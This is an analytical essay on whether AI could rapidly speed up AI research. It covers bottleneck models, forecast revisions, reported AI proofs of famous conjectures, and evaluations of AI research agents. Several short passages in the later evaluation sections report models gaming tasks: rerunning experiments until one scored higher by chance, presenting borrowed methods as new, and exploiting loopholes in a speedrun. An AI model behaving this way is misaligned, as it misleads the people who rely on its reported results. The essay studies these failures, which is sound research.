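The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that self-improving AI is unlikely to keep accelerating until it is vastly more intelligent than humans. He considers the claim that it will do so extraordinary and thinks it needs correspondingly strong evidence. He also gives reasons to expect a slowdown: good ideas become harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, hardware has physical limits, and exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance.

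The last point depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by about ten, so the odds grow exponentially when the rating rises steadily. Nobody knows which scale corresponds to usefulness in research.

Davidson and Houlden's model already assumes that ideas get harder to find, so the disagreement is partly about how quickly the difficulty grows. Their β of 0.25 means that a 1% improvement in software slows further percentage growth by 0.25% for the same research input. Data from Bloom and colleagues imply a β of about 0.2 for computer chips but 3.1 for the American economy. If software resembled the whole economy, r would be only about 0.1. Treating software like chips is reasonable, since both have improved very quickly, but past improvement came with rapidly growing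 computing power.

Thorstad's argument is strongest against acceleration that continues for many orders of magnitude. It is weaker against the claim that three years of progress could happen in one year, because most of that progress could come from the initial burst.

### Bottlenecks in experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and thinking faster does not make those tests run faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate from informal polls that a researcher at a leading company would work at 40% of the current pace with a tenth of the computing power. They extrapolate that a staff working 30 times as fast would make progress only about seven times as fast, because each researcher would have a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought.

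Kokotajlo and Lifland expect better research taste, meaning better choice of experiments, to avoid much of the problem of limited computing power. If an AI chooses experiments that are ten times as valuable, the company learns ten times as much from the same computing power. They use this to answer critics who argue that any task AI can't speed up will limit the whole process. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't shorten it, faster work on everything else can at most double the pace. Choosing better experiments could raise the pace further, because researchers would learn more from each one.

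The answer is convincing for moderate improvements but may not hold for very large ones. In Epoch AI's illustration, the superstar learns something from three experiments out of ten. Perfect choices would produce ten useful results, only 3.3 times as many. Any further gain would have to come from more important results. A superhuman researcher might well find more important questions, but we can't tell from human researchers' success rates how much more important those questions would be.

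Benjamin Jones, the economist who described the burden of knowledge, models more severe bottlenecks in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He divides research into many tasks, some done by machines and some by people. A parameter, θ, determines how far strength in one task can make up for weakness in another. At his preferred value of −1, overall output is a harmonic mean across tasks, which depends heavily on the weakest ones. For example, if two equally important tasks start at 1 and one improves without limit, the harmonic mean rises only to 2.

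Suppose that a third of a research budget goes to tasks that machines do, and that machines become infinitely good at them. Removing the delay from these tasks makes research 1.5 times as fast. Spending the saved third on the remaining tasks gives another factor of 1.5, for a total gain of 2.25 times. If only half of the machine tasks are suitable for AI, and the rest need equipment such as microscopes, the total gain falls to 1.44 times.

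Research speeds up much more when AI also takes over tasks that people now do. With infinitely capable machines, research could go up to 4 times as fast if a quarter of the human tasks were automated, 9 times if half were, and 225 times if 90% were. The share of tasks that AI can do therefore matters more in this model than how well it does them. Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where almost every task is intellectual, and smaller gains in drug development and particle physics.

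Jones bases θ = −1 on an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found strong bottlenecks in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. But that study compared teams of people with different records, so its findings may not apply to people working with superhuman machines. Jones also notes that computers now do regression calculations in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much. This is good evidence that a huge advantage in a narrow task can be worth little.

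Research taste may be a different kind of advantage, and its estimated effect on research speed depends heavily on how it is modeled. Suppose an AI has 50 times the median researcher's taste. In the AI Futures Model, this makes research 50 times as fast before any limits apply. If choosing experiments is instead one of Jones's tasks and takes a tenth of the budget, becoming 50 times as productive at it makes research only about 20% faster. Jones's approach fits an AI that makes the same choices more quickly, while the AI Futures Project's approach fits one that makes better choices, provided that much better experiments exist and the company can afford to run them.

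### Ideas beyond human reach

Returns to research ability could also be higher above the human range than within it. The best human researchers compete with others who are nearly as good and who have already found many of the ideas that the best could find. The first AI to surpass every human researcher would have no such competitors, so it could find ideas that are easy for it but were nearly impossible for earlier researchers.

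Davidson has suggested looking for this effect among the most able humans. If it is strong, each SD should be worth more near the top, where researchers have fewer rivals. In the 12-person survey, one SD was worth about the same near the top as over the whole upper half. But the best researcher at an AI company still has close rivals at other companies, so the survey is a weak test of the effect for a researcher with no close rivals.

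The advantage would also be smaller if AI improves gradually, because each new model would find only the ideas that the previous model had missed. Davidson and Houlden similarly warn that AI systems too weak to automate all research may still use up many of the easiest software improvements before stronger systems arrive.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have another reason to expect high returns above the human range. They see no sign that human taste is near a ceiling, and guess that the best researcher from a thousand or a million Earths might have ten times the taste of the best on this one. Their own survey suggests a smaller gain. On a bell curve, the best person from a million Earths would be only about two SDs above the best person on one Earth. If taste increases 1.5 times per SD, that person would have roughly twice as much. A tenfold gain would require a much heavier tail or a mind not limited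 to human variation. AI could be such a mind, but differences between humans would then be a poor guide to what it could achieve.

### Revised forecasts

The AI Futures Project has changed its expected dates several times. *AI 2027* described a superhuman coder in March 2027, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast put superintelligence about a year later. The December 2025 model made the expected date for full automation of coding three to five years later, mainly because it predicted smaller gains from AI systems that can automate only part of the research. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Later in 2026, Lifland raised the estimated taste of the best human researcher from 3.7 to 4 times the median, still below the 5.3 at which the original median case would begin to accelerate.

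The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately and substantially slow development. Previously, even the earliest of their forecasts gave only even odds of its arrival before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

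## What AI systems now show about returns to research ability

Direct evidence about research beyond the human range began to appear in November 2026, when AI systems solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In tests of less clearly defined research that year, AI systems did much worse than good human researchers.

### Four open problems in five days

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). If true, it limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from the standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

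On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof extends an argument by Stepanov that settles a similar hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses a function that equals zero many times over at the same points, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this "multiplicity". Alpöge had a simplified problem in which two ideas worked together, and he identified the setting where they might also work together on the real problem. Claude then supplied many of the steps. For instance, to count primes up to X, it suggested a chain of about √X theta lifts, a standard transformation, each imitating a little multiplicity.

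Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics involved. His timeline begins on October 6, but the proof took more than six weeks of preparation. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he had planned to attempt the problem since his student days, and that Quanta Magazine described months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude.

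The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirming that the code proves the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Several independently written checkers also accepted it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports further successful checks, including some of a 76,000-line version that a team at Anthropic posted five days after the original. Mathematicians are taking longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide for them, written with the help of three AI systems, still relies on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove.

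On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with n rows, calculating the determinant takes roughly n³ additions and multiplications, while the best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ. Valiant conjectured that no method for the permanent could keep the number of steps below a fixed power of n.

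Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows the permanent needs at least about e^(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps, for some constant c, and that OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Anthropic's bound equals n^(c(log n)^(1/3)), so the exponent grows slowly with n, doubling between n = 1,000 and n = 10²⁴. The true number of steps could still be anywhere between Anthropic's bound and 2ⁿ.

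According to the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of VP≠VNP about four hours apart, and Claude wrote Anthropic's proof, the accompanying paper and the Lean version. OpenAI's proof also has a machine-checkable version. The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

The next day, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, who studies optimization, called the field's two big open problems. One concerns linear programming, which finds the best plan under simple constraints, such as the cheapest diet that provides enough of every nutrient. Mathematicians have had provably efficient methods since 1979, but these take more steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits. The new algorithm is "strongly polynomial", which means the number of arithmetic steps has a limit that depends only on the number of variables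 and constraints.

OpenAI's other result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a weaker form of a conjecture from 1957. The possible plans in a linear programming problem form a many-dimensional polyhedron, and according to the conjecture, a fairly short path along the edges joins any two corners. The widely used simplex method moves along these edges, so the disproof means no version of it can be fast from every starting corner. The disproof also passed Lean's checks.

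### Out of reach or used up

Falling research productivity could mean that few good ideas remain, or that many remain but are too hard for human researchers to find. In mathematics, the November results favour the second explanation. The Riemann proof developed from an argument that mathematicians had known for about half a century. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. As with CRISPR, much of the material was available long before anyone put it together. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP seem to have needed more new material. Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge thinks they go far beyond earlier techniques, according to 张.

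But a problem's age exaggerates how much longer humans would have needed to solve it. By a common rule of thumb, a problem still unsolved after a certain amount of effort has an even chance of being solved with the same amount again. If the effort that mathematicians devote to the Riemann hypothesis doubles every 20 years, the next 20 years will bring about as much effort as all the years since 1859. Humans would then have an even chance of solving it within another 20 years, not another 167. The counterfactual contribution would still be large, since few human discoveries come two decades early.

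The proofs of VP ≠ VNP are also a case of simultaneous discovery. Neither company's model was indispensable, because the other company had a proof too, although one company may have hurried to publish after seeing its rival's result. As with equally able human rivals, we can learn little from this about the value of the ability that both models had.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, warns that reports of AI contributions to AI research are biased towards successes, and the same is probably true in mathematics. Nobody has published a list of the famous problems these models failed to solve. OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt, but nobody can calculate a success rate without the number of attempts that produced nothing.

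The gain may also be partly temporary, because these models had decades of accumulated problems to work on and later models will have only those that remain. Four famous results in five days are therefore stronger evidence of a large initial gain from greater ability than of a lasting acceleration.

A problem's fame is also a poor measure of how useful its solution is. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and most computer scientists already believed that VP ≠ VNP. Existing methods solve most practical linear programming problems quickly. The practical value of these proofs will depend mainly on whether people or machines can apply the proofs' methods to other problems.

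### Open-ended research

A proof has a precise target, and a computer can check whether the proof reaches it, but most research has neither advantage. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test by Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a method for improving an AI after its main training. Each model had 3,000 hours on the specialized chips used to train AI, and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a method people had recently invented, which neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

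On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training considerably. Adjusting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both presented borrowed methods as new in their write-ups.

The human method was a demanding comparison because it was a published success. Other researchers presumably tried ideas that failed, and nobody gave a typical researcher the same 3,000 hours and instructions. The 15% therefore measures how far the model fell short of a good human result, which may be well above what an average researcher would achieve.

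Newer models did better, but apparently because their training data included the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing it. Fable 5.1 attempted the same but stopped after several experiments gave disappointing results. No model matched the human result, even with the method available, so part of the difficulty is in carrying out an idea and interpreting noisy results.

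Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the central questions of two unpublished AI papers to Claude Opus 4.8, running as an agent that could use computers and the internet by itself. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 of model usage, plus separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

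The two agents did all the engineering without help. They debugged rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix. Their first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the human authors' early ideas. But they dropped these ideas after small, weak experiments, and both abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours. Automated reviewers repeatedly rejected their drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

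Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, so the choice of model does not explain them. However, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They disclosed this and published the reviews.

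Shockley's eight steps help explain how an AI can prove famous theorems and still fail at ordinary research. The agents were good at working on a problem, but poor at recognizing a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop, writing clearly and using criticism. Suppose an agent matches a human at four of the steps and has a third of the human's chance of success at each of the other four. If the chances multiply, the agent publishes 1/81 as often as the human. Doubling its chance at each weak step would raise its output 16-fold. Agents can therefore do poorly on whole projects even when returns to ability are high, and their results could improve abruptly.

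Choosing between research directions is one of the steps in research that AI systems do less well, and forecasters consider it especially important. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested whether models could pick the proposal an experienced researcher preferred in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Fable 5, reached 60%, and the rest scored within the range expected from guessing.

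Even the best score is weak evidence of judgement, because if all 19 models had guessed independently, there would have been a roughly two-in-five chance of at least one reaching about 60%. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is harder to explain by guessing. Part of the models' difficulty may be easy to fix. Their judgements depended too much on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, and removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs of proposals prompted by the same question.

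The expert judgements used as the standard are uncertain too. Before discussing the proposals, the ten researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Baig and colleagues raised agreement by having researchers discuss their ratings in pairs and by keeping only confident judgements with a clear difference in scores. The benchmark also can't detect superhuman taste, because a model that correctly rated highly a proposal the experts disliked would lose a point.

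The gap between checkable and ordinary work has not closed, though progress is fast and companies have since replaced the models used in these tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two named in the title, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

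### Ideas waiting for experiments

In laboratory science, even a very good idea must be tested. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its general-purpose GPT-6 models can design new proteins with specialized biology models that help supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to the outlet UA.News. At that rate, a laboratory tests about nine designs for each one that works. A perfect designer would need only one test, so greater ability could reduce the number of tests needed to find a binding protein by at most a factor of nine. Any larger gain would have to come from choosing better targets or designing proteins that do more than bind.

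A study by researchers at Google and MIT reports growing backlogs of untested hypotheses. When tests are scarce, producing ten times as many hypotheses may add little, but choosing well among them becomes more valuable. Suppose a laboratory can test only one of 100 proposals, whose quality follows a bell curve. A perfect judge's choice would average 2.5 standard deviations (SDs) above the mean. A judge who recognizes the better of two random proposals 77% of the time would gain about 1.9 SDs, and one who is right 60% of the time would gain about 0.8. The TASTE scores come from pairs with a clear winner, so both the experts and Fable 5 would probably score lower on random pairs.

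A proof checker gives mathematicians a nearly perfect way to judge proofs, which is one reason AI results in mathematics may be a poor guide to AI results in other fields.

### Ability, speed, copies, breadth and checking

An AI that solves a famous problem may be a more able researcher than any human. It may also have worked faster, run in many copies, known more mathematics or been able to discard its mistakes with little effort. The Riemann proof involved several of these advantages. Alpöge generated more than 250,000 pages of argument before deciding to release only the code. At ten pages a day, a person would need 68 years to write that much. The 76,000-line version shows that most of this length was unnecessary, but a human could not have explored the problem so wastefully. Claude also knew branches of number theory that Alpöge did not.

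Running many copies of an AI system is more useful when a computer can check their work. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. The proof checker Lean lets a computer find the correct proof among thousands of plausible wrong ones, which a person would otherwise have to do. Someone who sees only the correct proof could therefore mistake the result of many weak attempts for that of a single brilliant one.

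How long a problem stayed open is also a poor measure. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes* reports that a statistics professor at the University of Pennsylvania used the model to settle an open question about controlling false discoveries. Thirty years is about 175,000 times as long as 90 minutes, but most of that difference reflects how rarely people worked on the question.

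Comparing successive AI models is more informative than comparing AI with humans. Earlier models were trained on much of the same mathematics, could be run in as many copies and could use Lean, yet nobody used them to prove the Riemann hypothesis or VP ≠ VNP. This suggests that newer models succeeded because of greater ability. But companies may also have used far more computing power on these problems in November than before, and they have not published enough to rule this out.

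Several experiments have kept more conditions equal. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had 18 models compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, without internet access. Over 153 runs, the models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the rest. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, so the better models did better mainly by using known ideas well.

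*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest to train an image classifier quickly, in which each model could generate the same amount of text. Fable beat the existing record by 7.6%. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not beat it, and most of their gains came from shortening the training schedule. A gain of 7.6% understates the difference in ability if the record was already close to the limit. But Fable also exploited loopholes in the task, and doing so would be worthless in real research.

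The closest comparison is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training script run faster. Each participant had eight hours of active working time. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because assignment was random, the participants' own skill should not favour either model. But this was a small pilot on one task with an easily measured goal, and the speed-up includes any difference in how quickly the two models work.

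A better test would give a stronger and a weaker model the same new problems, tools, human help, computing power and time, and would count every failure. Graders would not know which model had done the work. The weaker model would then get 10 or 100 times as many attempts. If the stronger model solves half of the problems at the first attempt, and the weaker one has a 1% chance of solving each problem per attempt, the weaker one needs 69 attempts per problem to do as well, so one copy of the stronger model would match 69 copies of the weaker one. If the weaker model never catches up, no number of copies can replace the greater ability. The test would need to include some problems whose solutions are easy to check and some whose solutions are hard to check, because the result could differ greatly between them.

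Forecasters need to know the value of one human SD of research ability above the human range, but they cannot yet estimate it from these experiments. An estimate would require human researchers with a wide range of past achievements to work on the same problems as the AI systems, with the same resources. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 differ by half an SD of human ability or by three, and a speed-up of 1.8 times would imply a much higher value per SD if the difference were half an SD.
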